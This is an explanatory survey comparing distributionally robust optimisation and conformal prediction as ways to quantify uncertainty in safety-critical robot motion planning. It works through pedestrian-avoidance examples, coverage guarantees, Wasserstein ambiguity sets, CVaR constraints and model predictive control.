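# Distributionally robust and conformal uncertainty quantification for safety-critical planning: what each guarantees and where each is conservative

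## What a safe planner needs to know about uncertainty

Distributionally robust optimisation and conformal prediction are statistical methods for making decisions when the exact probabilities are unknown. Engineers use both to plan the motion of robots, cars and other machines that share space with people. A distributionally robust planner considers a set of probability distributions and looks for a plan that is safe enough under the worst of them. A conformal planner uses recorded prediction errors to draw a region that should contain the true outcome with a stated probability, and plans around that region. Both methods come with a mathematical guarantee, but the safety margins it requires lead to wider detours or, at worst, no plan at all.

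The two methods came from different research communities and use different terms. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats both as ways of estimating the same number from limited data. A small example shows what that number is.

### A robot, a pedestrian and a risk level

Tong (2025) points out in *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* that the flow of pedestrians makes these robots' trips hard to predict. For example, a robot about to pass a pedestrian walking towards it might predict where she will be in two seconds. The prediction will be off by some distance, but the robot must still end up at least half a metre from her actual position.

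Demanding that half metre in every conceivable case would keep the robot in its depot, since she could always turn and run straight at it. *DR2-MPPI* (2026), a paper on a controller for robots among moving obstacles, calls safety under every possible outcome generally impractical for this reason. Designers therefore accept a small probability of failure, the risk level δ, and impose a chance constraint:

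P(distance between robot and pedestrian ≥ 0.5 m) ≥ 1 − δ

The requirement is stricter for a whole trip. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the distance holds at all time steps of the mission together. For now, we consider a single time step with δ = 0.1. This value is far too loose for a real pavement, but it keeps the arithmetic readable.

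The constraint is easier to handle if a single number describes each prediction error. Let the score be the distance between the predicted and true positions. If the robot stays at least 0.5 + q metres from the *predicted* position, then it is at least half a metre from the pedestrian whenever the score is at most q. The chance constraint therefore holds if the score is at most q with probability at least 0.9. The smallest such q is the 0.9-quantile of the score. (In general, the p-quantile of a distribution is the smallest value that a draw stays at or below with probability at least p.) If the 0.9-quantile is 0.8 metres, the robot keeps at least 1.3 metres from the predicted position. This rule is slightly stricter than the chance constraint because it also limits errors that are harmless, where the pedestrian is further from the robot than predicted.

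Nobody knows the quantile, because nobody knows the distribution of the errors. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, add that the motion of several people over many time steps is so high-dimensional and nonlinear that the chance constraint would take too much computation to be practical. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026) describes the classical solution, which is to assume linear dynamics and Gaussian noise. The quantile then follows from a formula, but the plan's safety depends on the Gaussian assumption, which doesn't hold for pedestrians who stop to answer the phone.

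The designer has a log of K earlier occasions on which the robot predicted a position and then recorded where the pedestrian actually went. This gives K scores, which form the calibration set. They have to come from encounters that were not used to train the predictor, since a predictor's errors tend to be smaller on its training data than on new data.

### A set of distributions or a set of outcomes

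The log supports two different descriptions of what might happen next. An ambiguity set is a set of probability distributions, any of which the planner treats as possibly the true one. Each distribution specifies how often the pedestrian would stand in each place. A prediction region is a set of outcomes, here a disc on the pavement around her predicted position, and each point in it is a place where she might stand.

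A planner that uses an ambiguity set accepts a path only if the probability of collision is at most δ under every distribution in the set. If it uses a prediction region instead, the path must keep the robot a safe distance from every position in the region.

The difference matters because the two approaches use probability at different stages. With a prediction region, the designer uses the risk level to draw the disc, and the planner then only has to avoid it. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) similarly calibrates a threshold on the gap between the robot's modelled and actual trajectories, tightens the planning constraints by that threshold, and proves that any plan that solves the tightened problem also meets the original chance constraint. With an ambiguity set, the planner still handles probabilities when it compares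 paths. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances*, for example, computes the exact worst-case collision probability over its set. This is more work, but it lets the planner distinguish positions where the pedestrian might plausibly be from those where she almost certainly won't be, whereas a prediction region treats every position inside the disc the same.

The designer can enlarge both descriptions. A larger disc keeps the robot further from the obstacle, and so does a larger ambiguity radius, which is the size of an ambiguity set built as a ball around a central distribution. In the simulations of *Distributionally Robust Safe Motion Planning with Contextual Information* (2025), the vehicle's minimum distance to the obstacle grew with the radius.

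Neither kind of planner has to commit to one path for the whole trip. Under model predictive control (MPC), the robot plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step, looks again and replans. It can then leave a good deal less room around the pedestrian, because her position in half a second is much easier to predict than her position in ten seconds. Lindemann and colleagues steered a simulated robot around three pedestrians while minimising an objective that penalised speed and so roughly tracked distance travelled. Over 500 test runs, the objective averaged 414 with a plan fixed at the start and 367.1 with replanning.

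### What a calibration set can guarantee

The log is informative about the next encounter only if the two have something in common. The usual assumption is that all the scores are independent draws from one distribution. Conformal prediction needs only a weaker condition, exchangeability, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines as the joint distribution of the data staying the same when the data are reordered. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition. So do 31 encounters picked at random, without replacement, from a fixed archive of 500, although they are not independent, because picking one encounter rules out picking it again. Thirty encounters from dry afternoons followed by one on an icy morning do not satisfy it, because the ice changes the distribution of the last score.

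Suppose now that the log holds 30 scores. The smallest recorded score that bounds a new score with probability at least 90% is the 28th smallest. If the scores are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 31 places in the combined ranking, so it falls at or below the 28th smallest recorded score with probability 28/31, just over 90%. The 27th smallest is the 0.9-quantile of the recorded scores, since 27 is 90% of 30, but it bounds the new score with probability only 27/31, or 87%.

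That 90% is an average over calibration datasets as well as future encounters. If 100 teams each recorded their own 30 encounters with the same population of pedestrians, computed a threshold once and shipped their robots, their thresholds would differ. So would their coverage, meaning the share of future encounters in which the prediction error stays within the threshold. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) describes how coverage varies. For independent scores from a continuous distribution, the coverage of a team that uses the k-th smallest of n scores as its threshold follows the Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, whatever the pedestrians are like. With 30 scores and a 90% target, the paper puts the chance of coverage below 85% at about 0.15 and below 80% at about 0.04. The remaining entries in the table follow from the same law.

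| Threshold that every team uses | Average coverage | Teams below 90% | Teams below 85% | Teams below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28th smallest of 30 scores | 90.3% | about 41 | about 15 | about 4 |
| Largest of 30 scores | 96.8% | about 4 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |

The upper row shows marginal coverage, which means that the region contains the truth with probability at least 1 − δ on average over calibration sets and new cases. Coverage is below 1 − δ for 41 of the teams, and higher coverage for the other teams makes up for it. No team can tell from its own 30 scores which group it is in.

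The lower row satisfies a stronger condition called calibration-conditional coverage. With confidence 1 − β over the draw of the calibration set, the resulting region covers new cases with probability at least 1 − δ. With β = 0.05, the expected number of teams reaching 90% coverage must be at least 95 out of 100. Thirty scores are barely enough for this, and each team must use its largest recorded error as the threshold. As Long and colleagues explain, a finite log never fully determines the unseen tail of the distribution, so no finite threshold can guarantee 90% coverage for every team (β = 0) without further assumptions about how people move.

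The guarantee a designer needs depends on how often they calibrate. A company that recalibrates every week in every city collects many calibration logs, so a guarantee that holds on average over logs is useful to it. A manufacturer that calibrates once and copies the threshold to ten thousand robots relies on a single log, and if that log is unrepresentative, the entire fleet is affected.

The safety theorem of Lindemann and colleagues is marginal, while distributionally robust guarantees are more often calibration-conditional, because the designer picks an ambiguity set that contains the true distribution with confidence 1 − β. A marginal conformal planner that keeps a smaller safety margin than a distributionally robust one may therefore be meeting a weaker requirement. Long and colleagues avoid this unequal comparison by holding both methods to the calibration-conditional standard.

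### Measuring conservatism

Conservatism is safety margin beyond what the true distribution would require. Researchers measure it in several ways, and the measures don't always agree.

The most direct measure of conservatism compares the threshold with the true quantile. If a robot allows for an error of 1.0 metre when 0.8 would be enough, it leaves 20 centimetres more room than it needs. The comparison works only in simulation, because the experimenter must already know the distribution. In one such test by Long and colleagues, the true 0.9-quantile was 1.282, and a threshold built from 1,000 scores averaged 1.550, which is 21% too high.

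Measuring how far coverage exceeds the target requires only test data. Lindemann and colleagues set a target of 95% and found that 498 of 500 test trajectories stayed inside their regions, when 475 would have been enough. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) makes the same measurement for its own regions, which contained 973 of 1,000 test trajectories, and for those of the earlier method, which contained 984. Both kept the guarantee, so the lower count is the better result.

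The extra safety margin needed to raise coverage from 95% to 99% depends on how much the large prediction errors vary in size. It may be only a few centimetres if most of them are about the same size, but as wide as the pavement if a handful of pedestrians do something wildly unexpected.

An operator will probably notice unsolved planning problems first. When the prediction regions grow large enough to block every route, the robot stops and waits, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Lindemann and colleagues encountered it in a simulated street crossing with four pedestrians, where no single plan fixed at the start could satisfy all the constraints over the long time span. Replanning does not always help. In the pedestrian study of *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees*, the benchmark controller classified the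 target location as safe at the start but unsafe two steps later, and its planning problem became unsolvable mid-run. A planner may also fail because the pavement really is full, so an unsolved problem counts as conservatism only if a planner that knew the true distribution would have found a way through.

### How the assumptions fail

A guarantee is only as good as its assumptions, and these can fail in ways that call for different remedies.

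Too little data is the least serious problem. With 30 scores from the right pedestrians, everything in the table above holds, and the designer's only difficulty is choosing between a large margin and a real chance of an unlucky log. More recordings reduce both the margin needed and that chance.

A model is wrong when some part of the planner's mathematics misdescribes the world, for example when the noise isn't Gaussian or the robot doesn't brake as its equations predict. Lindemann and colleagues had this problem in the street crossing, where their simplified equations for the car did not match the car in the simulator. They added slack variables, which let the controller give up some of the required margin so that the planning problem stayed solvable. One of 100 test runs then violated the safety constraint, well within the 5% they had allowed, but the theorem covers only a controller that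 keeps the full margin. A poor *predictor* is not a wrong model, because the conformal method accounts for its errors. If the software predicts pedestrians' movements badly, the recorded errors are large and, as Angelopoulos and colleagues stress, the conformal region grows to match. The guarantee still holds, even if the region becomes too big to be useful.

The trajectories a robot meets in use may also follow a different distribution from those collected for calibration. Rahaman and colleagues call this distribution shift and list traffic density, road visibility and social norms among its causes. For example, a quantile estimated from recordings of summer afternoons will be wrong for people hurrying home in the dark, and more summer recordings would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. The robot can also cause the shift itself, if a pedestrian sees it coming and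 steps aside. Lindemann and colleagues assume that this does not happen, and argue that the assumption is roughly true of a car that drives cautiously enough to leave pedestrians' behaviour unchanged.

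## The case for planning against a set of distributions

A planner that relies on a single estimated distribution may be unsafe if the estimate is wrong. Robust control avoids probabilities and plans for the worst disturbance within known bounds. In *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) say this approach is often overly conservative because it ignores what the designer knows about which disturbances are likely. Stochastic control uses that knowledge but needs the full distribution, which may be hard to obtain and may not match the real environment.

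Distributionally robust planning is a compromise. The disturbance is random, but even the worst distribution in the ambiguity set must meet the chance constraint.

Chen and colleagues model planning against a set of distributions as a game. At each time step the controller chooses an action, and then an imaginary opponent picks a distribution from the set. The opponent can make a pedestrian more likely to lunge at the robot, but it can't choose that outcome directly, as the opponent in robust control could. It can also pick a different distribution at every step, which suits an environment that changes over time. If the true distribution is fixed, this freedom makes the controller more conservative than necessary. Chen and colleagues accept this because forcing the opponent to commit to one distribution would make the problem intractable.

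Supporters of the approach argue most often against the Gaussian assumption. Renganathan, Shames and Summers (2020), in *Towards Integrated Perception and Motion Planning with Distributionally Robust Risk Constraints*, object that this assumption, made to keep computation manageable, can lead to badly miscalculated risk. They report that their own planner, which uses an ambiguity set instead, is no more computationally complex than one that assumes Gaussian distributions.

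### Fixing only the mean and covariance

The simplest ambiguity set contains every distribution with a given mean and covariance. The covariance measures how widely each coordinate spreads and how the coordinates vary together. For a robot approaching a pedestrian, the relevant error is the one along the line between them. Let X be how much closer she is than predicted, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. We want the smallest extra distance m such that X reaches m with probability at most δ, whatever the shape of the distribution.

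Take any number c ≥ 0. Whenever X ≥ m, the square (X + c)² is at least (m + c)². But the average of (X + c)² over all cases is only σ² + c², which limits how common those cases can be:

P(X ≥ m) ≤ (σ² + c²) / (m + c)²

The right-hand side is smallest at c = σ²/m, where it equals σ²/(σ² + m²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives

m = σ √((1 − δ)/δ)

This is the one-sided Chebyshev margin. The table compares it with the margin for a Gaussian distribution, both in standard deviations.

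| Risk level δ | Any distribution with this mean and spread | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.00 | 1.28 |
| 0.05 | 4.36 | 1.64 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 2.33 |
| 0.001 | 31.61 | 3.09 |

If σ is 30 cm and δ is 0.01, the robot has to leave about 3 metres of extra room, whereas a planner that assumes a Gaussian distribution would leave 70 cm.

A better derivation would not reduce the margin, because one distribution in the set requires all of it. For δ = 0.05, that distribution describes a pedestrian who is 0.23 standard deviations further away than predicted 19 times out of 20, and 4.36 standard deviations closer the remaining time. These errors have the mean and standard deviation that the set specifies, but no real pedestrian moves like this. A designer who is sure that the errors have a single peak could exclude this distribution. *Distributionally Robust Density Control with Wasserstein Ambiguity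 Sets* (Pilipovsky and Tsiotras, 2024) defines sets with restrictions of this kind, but imposes none in its own controller.

These sets, called moment sets, are easy to plan with. *Distributionally Robust RRT with Risk Allocation* (Ekenberg, Renganathan and Olofsson, 2022) uses one in a sampling-based planner built on a rapidly exploring random tree (RRT). The planner grows a tree of possible trajectories by trying out controls from states it has already reached. The robot has linear dynamics, so the mean and covariance of its position at one step determine those at the next, whatever the shape of the noise. A new branch stays in the tree only if the robot's mean position lies beyond at least one side of each obstacle by the Chebyshev margin. A Gaussian planner would do the same calculation with a smaller multiplier.

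Inverting the formula shows that the worst-case collision probability for an obstacle z standard deviations away is at most 1/(1 + z²). Ekenberg and colleagues use this bound to allocate risk to each obstacle according to the risk it poses, whereas earlier planners divided the total risk budget equally among obstacles and time steps. An obstacle 30 standard deviations away then uses about 0.1 percentage points of the budget.

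All this assumes that the designer knows the mean and covariance. More data would improve estimates of both, but even with perfect estimates, the set would still contain the strange pedestrian's distribution and the margin would still be 4.36 standard deviations.

### Distributions close to the data

A log of K recorded errors contains more information than their mean and covariance. The empirical distribution keeps all of that information by assigning probability 1/K to each error. A Wasserstein ball is the set of all distributions within Wasserstein distance ε of the empirical distribution, where ε is called the ambiguity radius.

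The 1-Wasserstein distance between two distributions P and Q is the cost of the cheapest way to turn one into the other by moving probability mass:

W(P, Q) = min E‖x − y‖

Here x has distribution P, y has distribution Q, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing them. Each pairing describes a way to move the mass of P onto Q, and the expectation is the average distance moved. Moving every sample by 20 cm gives an average distance of 0.2 metres, as does moving a tenth of the mass by 2 metres. A ball of radius 0.2 metres therefore allows for both a predictor that is always slightly off and one that is occasionally very wrong.

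Unlike a moment set, a Wasserstein ball can shrink as data accumulate. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* makes this its main argument for Wasserstein sets, claiming that with enough samples the ball converges to the true distribution and the conservatism disappears.

This only helps if the true distribution is in the ball, and we can't determine how large a radius that requires from samples alone. Suppose the robot's tracker malfunctions in one encounter in a thousand and produces an error of a kilometre. A log of 30 encounters has a 97% chance of containing no malfunctions, but the possibility of one still adds about a metre to the Wasserstein distance between the log and the true distribution. A certified radius, meaning one for which the ball provably contains the true distribution with confidence 1 − β, therefore requires some assumption about errors nobody has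 seen, such as a bound on their size, a bound on their moments, or how quickly large errors become rare.

*Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* assumes that the designer knows the support, a bounded region that the disturbances never leave. The radius of its set of distributions is the sum of two terms. The first bounds the average distance between a set of K samples and the distribution they came from. The second allows for recorded samples that represent the distribution unusually poorly, and is proportional to the width of the support divided by √K.

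*Learn-To-Propagate* (Figueiredo, Jungers and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does not require known support. It uses some of the samples to draw a box and divide it into a handful of cells. Counting how many fresh samples land in each cell gives a confidence interval for that cell's probability, and the method computes the largest Wasserstein distance that these intervals allow. The resulting ball describes only what happens inside the box. The planner estimates an upper limit on the probability of landing outside the box and adds it to the collision risk, as though all of that mass hit an obstacle. The kilometre-long error then counts only for its probability of one in a thousand, regardless of its size.

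### Constraining the average of the worst cases

A ball contains infinitely many distributions, so a planner can't check them one by one. A common solution is to replace the chance constraint with a constraint on the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss in the worst δ fraction of cases. The new constraint is CVaR(L) ≤ 0, where the loss L is the required clearance minus the actual clearance, so a positive loss is a violation.

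The CVaR constraint is stricter than the chance constraint. If the worst δ fraction of losses averages at most zero, the mildest loss in that fraction is at most zero, and so is every loss outside it. The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose δ = 0.1 and there are 20 equally likely outcomes. In the worst one the robot comes 40 cm too close, and in the next worst it has 20 cm to spare. Only 5% of outcomes are violations, which is within the 10% limit, so the plan meets the chance constraint. But the two worst losses average 10 cm, so it fails the CVaR constraint.

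The main attraction of CVaR is that it is easier to optimise. Hota, Cherukuri and Lygeros (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, explain that the plans satisfying a chance constraint seldom form a convex set, in which any blend of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. One plan might fail in one 10% of cases and a second plan in a different 10%, while a blend of them fails in both. CVaR avoids this problem because of the formula

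CVaR(L) = min over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / δ }

If the loss is convex in the plan, the expression in braces is jointly convex in the plan and t, and minimising over t preserves convexity. A solver can then find the best plan without getting stuck at a local optimum.

Collision avoidance doesn't meet this condition. A robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but averaging the two paths sends it through the obstacle. The optimisation problem in *Wasserstein distributionally robust risk-constrained iterative MPC for motion planning* (Zolanvari and Cherukuri, 2023) therefore includes yes-or-no choices and grows with the number of samples. The paper makes it manageable either by clustering the samples and enlarging the ball to compensate, or by computing in advance a simpler region that is certain to satisfy the constraint.

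The controller in *DR2-MPPI* does not need convexity because it simulates over a thousand random control sequences at each step and gives more weight to the better ones, but it must evaluate risk very quickly. Moving an obstacle by one metre changes the clearance by at most one metre, so an adversary that can move the obstacle by at most ε on average does the most damage by concentrating all the movement in the worst δ fraction of cases. This raises the average loss in those cases by at most ε/δ. The worst-case CVaR is therefore at most the CVaR of the samples plus ε/δ, which takes almost no extra time to compute.

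Dividing by a small δ turns a small radius into a large margin. In a simulated roundabout with δ = 0.05, a radius of 9.4 cm added 1.88 metres of clearance around vehicles 80 cm long. The controller collided in 67 of 100 runs with a radius of zero and in none with a radius of 9.4 cm. However, a simpler risk-aware controller with a fixed clearance of 1.88 metres didn't collide either. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the vehicle needed a larger margin, but much weaker evidence for using an ambiguity set to choose it.

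### Moving the nearest samples first

A planner can also compute the exact worst-case collision probability over a Wasserstein ball around a finite number of samples. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* does this without solving an optimisation problem. The worst distribution in the ball puts as much mass as possible into the obstacle with a total movement of ε. Since the samples closest to the obstacle need the least movement, the algorithm sorts the samples by their distance to it and moves them in that order until the total reaches ε.

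Suppose a planned position has five samples, each with mass 0.2, at distances of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2, 2 and 3 metres from the obstacle, and the radius is 0.2 metres.

| Distance to obstacle | Cost of moving the whole sample | Mass moved | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 m | 0.16 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 1.2 m | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 m | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 m | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

Moving the nearest sample into the obstacle uses half of the budget. The remaining 0.1 can move only part of the next sample, a mass of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The worst-case collision probability is therefore 0.2 + 0.125 = 0.325, although none of the five samples is in the obstacle.

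At a risk level of 0.1, the planner would reject this position. It would accept the position if the radius were at most 5 cm, or if every sample were 1.5 metres farther from the obstacle. The check depends only on the distance from each sample to the nearest unsafe point, so the obstacles can have any shape.

This calculation is closely related to CVaR. Hota and colleagues proved, under mild conditions, that the worst-case collision probability is at most δ exactly when the nearest δ fraction of the probability mass lies, on average, at least ε/δ from the obstacle. In the example, the nearest 32.5% of the mass consists of 0.2 at 0.5 metres and 0.125 at 0.8 metres. Its average distance is 0.615 metres, which equals ε/δ = 0.2/0.325.

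If loss is defined as minus the distance to collision, that average distance is minus the CVaR of the loss. For a planner that uses this loss, a CVaR constraint on the samples, with ε/δ added, is therefore equivalent to the worst-case chance constraint and no more conservative. *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (2026) relies on this equivalence. Other planners use CVaR because it also depends on how severe the worst cases are. *Distributionally robust risk map for learning-based motion planning and control* (2021) gives this as a reason for preferring it to a chance constraint.

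### One guarantee for every plan

If the ambiguity set contains the true distribution, every plan that passes the check has a true collision probability of at most δ, however the planner chose it. Whether it does depends on the data and the world, but not on the plan. The set built from the log excludes the true distribution with probability at most β, so the guarantee holds for all plans that pass the check at once with probability at least 1 − β.

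Planning against a set of distributions is valuable because planners search through many plans. Suppose a planner without an ambiguity set tests each path against 30 recorded encounters and accepts it if none would have led to a collision. A path with a 20% collision probability passes with probability 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. But if the planner tries 10,000 such paths, about 12 will pass on average, and the planner may well choose one of them for being short. An ambiguity set that contains the true distribution rules this out, however many paths the planner tries.

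*Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* proves that, with confidence 1 − β, any plan its algorithm returns satisfies the chance constraints. The algorithm learns its ambiguity sets once for each robot and reuses them when the obstacles or the goal change. Figueiredo and colleagues prove a similar theorem for robots with nonlinear dynamics.

Both theorems limit the collision probability at each time step separately. A 1% limit at each of 50 steps would still allow collisions on up to half of all trips. Ekenberg and colleagues limit the probability for the whole trip and divide that limit among the steps, which gives a guarantee more useful to the passenger but makes the check at each step harder to pass.

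### Tuned and certified radii

The earliest planners of this kind used moment sets. Tyler Summers published a distributionally robust tree planner in 2018, and two years later Renganathan and colleagues developed the approach for robots that have to estimate their own position and the obstacles' from noisy sensors. *Risk Bounded Nonlinear Robot Motion Planning With Integrated Perception & Control* and *Distributionally Robust Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, both from 2022, also used moment sets. Covariance steering controls both the average of a robot's possible positions and how widely they spread.

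Wasserstein balls then became more common. The 2021 risk map placed them around learned predictions of obstacle motion, and Zolanvari and Cherukuri used them in MPC. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras worked out how a ball changes as the robot moves and designed feedback that steers the whole ball towards a target. Long, Yi and colleagues fed noisy sensor readings directly into a distributionally robust safety constraint and tested the result on real wheeled robots (*Sensor-Based Distributionally Robust Control for Safe Robot Navigation in Dynamic Environments*, 2024). *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Adaptive Covariance Steering* (2025) combined Wasserstein balls with covariance steering for uncertain systems.

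Few of these planners have the full guarantee, because it requires a certified radius. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* reports that, to its authors' knowledge, all earlier sampling-based planners with Wasserstein sets treat the radius as a tuning parameter, as do several MPC methods. The researchers, who favour the approach, suspect that the data and computation needed for certification put people off, and their own benchmark uses 100 million samples. The claim about earlier planners may be slightly too broad, since Long, Yi and colleagues credit a 2021 tree planner by Lathrop and colleagues with finite-sample safety guarantees.

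Some theorems assume that a suitable radius is given. Zolanvari and Cherukuri's safety result, for example, assumes a radius for which the ball contains the true distribution with the required confidence. A user still has to find such a radius.

With a tuned radius ε, the plan is guaranteed to be safe only if the true distribution lies within ε of the samples, and the designer can't say how likely that is. The radius still measures how much error in the distribution the plan can tolerate, so a designer can use it to compare plans. But a statement such as "95% confidence that the collision probability is at most 5%" needs a separate justification.

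Evidence that a radius is safe can come from testing. *DR2-MPPI* reports tuning its radii and claims no statistical coverage for them. It tried a range of values in preliminary runs and fixed one, and the controller then completed 100 more runs of the roundabout without a collision. If those runs were independent, they support 95% confidence that the collision probability per run is below 3%. This is a respectable result, but it applies to one controller in one simulated roundabout. A certified radius would still apply if the obstacles were rearranged, provided the error distribution stayed the same.

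Figueiredo and colleagues show that certification need not be very slow. The main difficulty is that the ball's radius can grow at every step as the planner propagates the ball through the robot's nonlinear dynamics. Their planner therefore returns to promising points in the tree, simulates the robot's path to them with fresh noise samples, and learns a new, smaller ball. On five simulated benchmarks, including a tractor-trailer, it found a certified plan in every trial, with average times from 0.08 to 56 seconds. Without the relearning step, it never found one. In 5,000 simulated runs of the plans on each benchmark, the robot never entered an unsafe state. The theorem requires a correct model of the dynamics and independent noise samples, and both were available in these simulations.

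## The case for planning against a calibrated region

An ambiguity set is hard to certify because it has to contain the whole distribution of prediction errors, including the tail of rare, enormous ones. Conformal prediction avoids this problem by estimating only the number the planner will use, a distance that bounds the next error with probability at least 1 − δ. The designer reads this distance off a sorted list of past errors, without needing to know the shape of the error distribution or how the predictor works. The predictor can be anything from a straight line drawn through recent positions to a large neural network.

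### Calibrating the region

The standard procedure, split conformal prediction, uses one part of the recorded data to train the predictor and the other to calibrate it. Suppose the calibration part holds K = 99 encounters with pedestrians, and the designer accepts a risk level of δ = 0.1.

1. Run the predictor on the start of each encounter to predict where the pedestrian will be two seconds later.
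2. Score each prediction by its distance from where she actually was.
3. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
4. Take the ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉-th smallest score, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Here 100 × 0.9 = 90, so this is the 90th smallest.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.9 metres, the prediction region for the next encounter is a disc of radius 0.9 metres around the predicted position. A robot that must stay at least 0.5 metres from the pedestrian then keeps at least 1.4 metres from the predicted position.

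The radius does not depend on the sizes of the nine larger scores. If the tracker malfunctioned in one of those encounters and recorded an error of a kilometre, the radius would still be 0.9 metres. In the earlier Wasserstein ball example, the possibility of such a malfunction added about a metre to the radius. The conformal region is smaller because its guarantee does not limit how large the remaining 10% of errors can be.

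The threshold also adapts to the shape of the distribution. Suppose the score is how much closer the pedestrian is than predicted, and these errors are Gaussian. The 90th smallest of 99 scores then averages about 1.3 standard deviations, close to the 1.28 that a designer who knew the distribution would use. A planner given only the mean and covariance has to allow 3 standard deviations.

### Why the region contains the truth

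The proof generalises the earlier ranking argument for 30 scores. Let S be the new score, let k = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, and let q be the k-th smallest recorded score. Assume for now that k is at most K and that no two scores are equal.

Sort the new score together with the K recorded ones. If the scores are exchangeable, every order is equally likely, so S has the same chance of landing in each of the K + 1 places. If S lands in one of the first k places, at most k − 1 recorded scores are smaller, so S is below q. If it lands any later, at least k recorded scores are smaller, and q is one of them. Therefore

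P(S ≤ q) = k/(K + 1) ≥ 1 − δ

With K = 99 scores and δ = 0.1, the coverage is exactly 90/100 if there are no ties, and ties can only increase it. For other values of δ, rounding up adds less than 1/(K + 1), so with 99 scores and no ties the coverage is always less than one percentage point above the target.

This coverage is marginal. For independent scores, coverage varies between logs of 99 encounters with a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

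If K is too small, k is larger than K and the required score doesn't exist. With eight scores and δ = 0.1, for example, the formula gives 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there is no ninth smallest score. The new score is the largest of the nine with probability 1/9, or 11%, which is more than the 10% the designer accepts, and the data don't limit how large it could be. The threshold is therefore set to infinity by convention, so the region covers the entire pavement and leaves the robot nowhere to go.

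*Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives the condition for a finite threshold, which simplifies to K + 1 ≥ 1/δ, where K is the number of scores and δ is the risk level. A risk level of 10% requires at least 9 scores, 1% requires 99 and 0.1% requires 999.

### Keeping a whole trip safe

In 2022, Lindemann and colleagues combined these regions with MPC. To their knowledge, this was the first planner for dynamic environments with a safety guarantee that required no assumptions about the predictor or the shape of the distribution.

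The calibration set consists of whole trajectories because separately recorded walks are exchangeable, whereas successive positions on one walk depend on each other and are not. With several pedestrians, the score at each time step is the largest error among them, so one radius applies to all of them. The designer calculates the radii in advance, one for each combination of planning time and future time step.

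At each time step, the robot observes the pedestrians, predicts their next few positions and looks up the radii. It then finds the path that minimizes its planning objective while staying at least 0.5 + C metres from each predicted position, where C is the radius for that time step, and carries out the first step. This is the earlier clearance rule with a separate radius for each time step, so the robot stays at least half a metre from everyone whose prediction error is at most C.

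The same approach works for other safety requirements. If moving a pedestrian by one metre changes the safety measure by at most L, a margin of L × C is enough.

Over a trip of T steps, the prediction error can exceed its bound at any step. Lindemann and colleagues calibrate each step at the stricter level δ/T, so that the failure probabilities add up to at most δ. Cleaveland and colleagues later found a less conservative method, which scores each trajectory by its largest error over all time steps and calibrates that score at level δ. If a new trajectory's score is within the threshold, so are all its errors.

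Errors usually grow with time, so the score has to weight them. Otherwise the last step would almost always determine the score, and the region for the first step would be as large as the region for the last. Suppose typical errors at three successive steps are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 metres. With weights of 9, 3 and 1, each weighted error is 0.9. If the calibrated threshold is 1.2, dividing it by the weights gives radii of 0.13, 0.4 and 1.2 metres. Cleaveland and colleagues optimise the weights on one part of the calibration data and compute the threshold on the rest. Using the same trajectories for both would fit the weights to the recorded errors better than to new ones, and the calibration scores would no longer be exchangeable with those of new trajectories.

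The theorem of Lindemann and colleagues for a robot that replans says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot meets its safety requirement at every step of the trip. It has these conditions:

- The planning problem has a solution at every time step.
- The robot's actions do not change the distribution of the pedestrians' trajectories.
- The calibration trajectories and the new one are independent draws from the same distribution.
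- The robot starts in a safe position, moves exactly as the planner's equations predict, and observes the pedestrians' current positions correctly.

The proof uses only the regions one step ahead. At each time step, the robot moves to a position that is clear of the region for that moment, so it stays safe if all T one-step prediction errors are within their radii. The larger regions further ahead keep the robot from steering into a place with no safe next step, but they don't contribute to the probability.

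The condition that a solution always exists assumes something about the outcome of planning that a designer can't check in advance. Lindemann and colleagues consider it reasonable if pedestrians don't move abruptly, since the region for a given moment usually shrinks as that moment approaches.

*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a planner for crowds that adjusts its radii as errors arrive, does not require this condition. Its controller treats the regions as penalties when it plans, then checks the resulting path against them. If the path fails, the controller looks for a slower or turning manoeuvre that passes, and brakes if it finds none. The bound on how often the robot comes too close adds the fraction of steps at which no path or manoeuvre passed the check. This bound is always available but only useful if that fraction is small.

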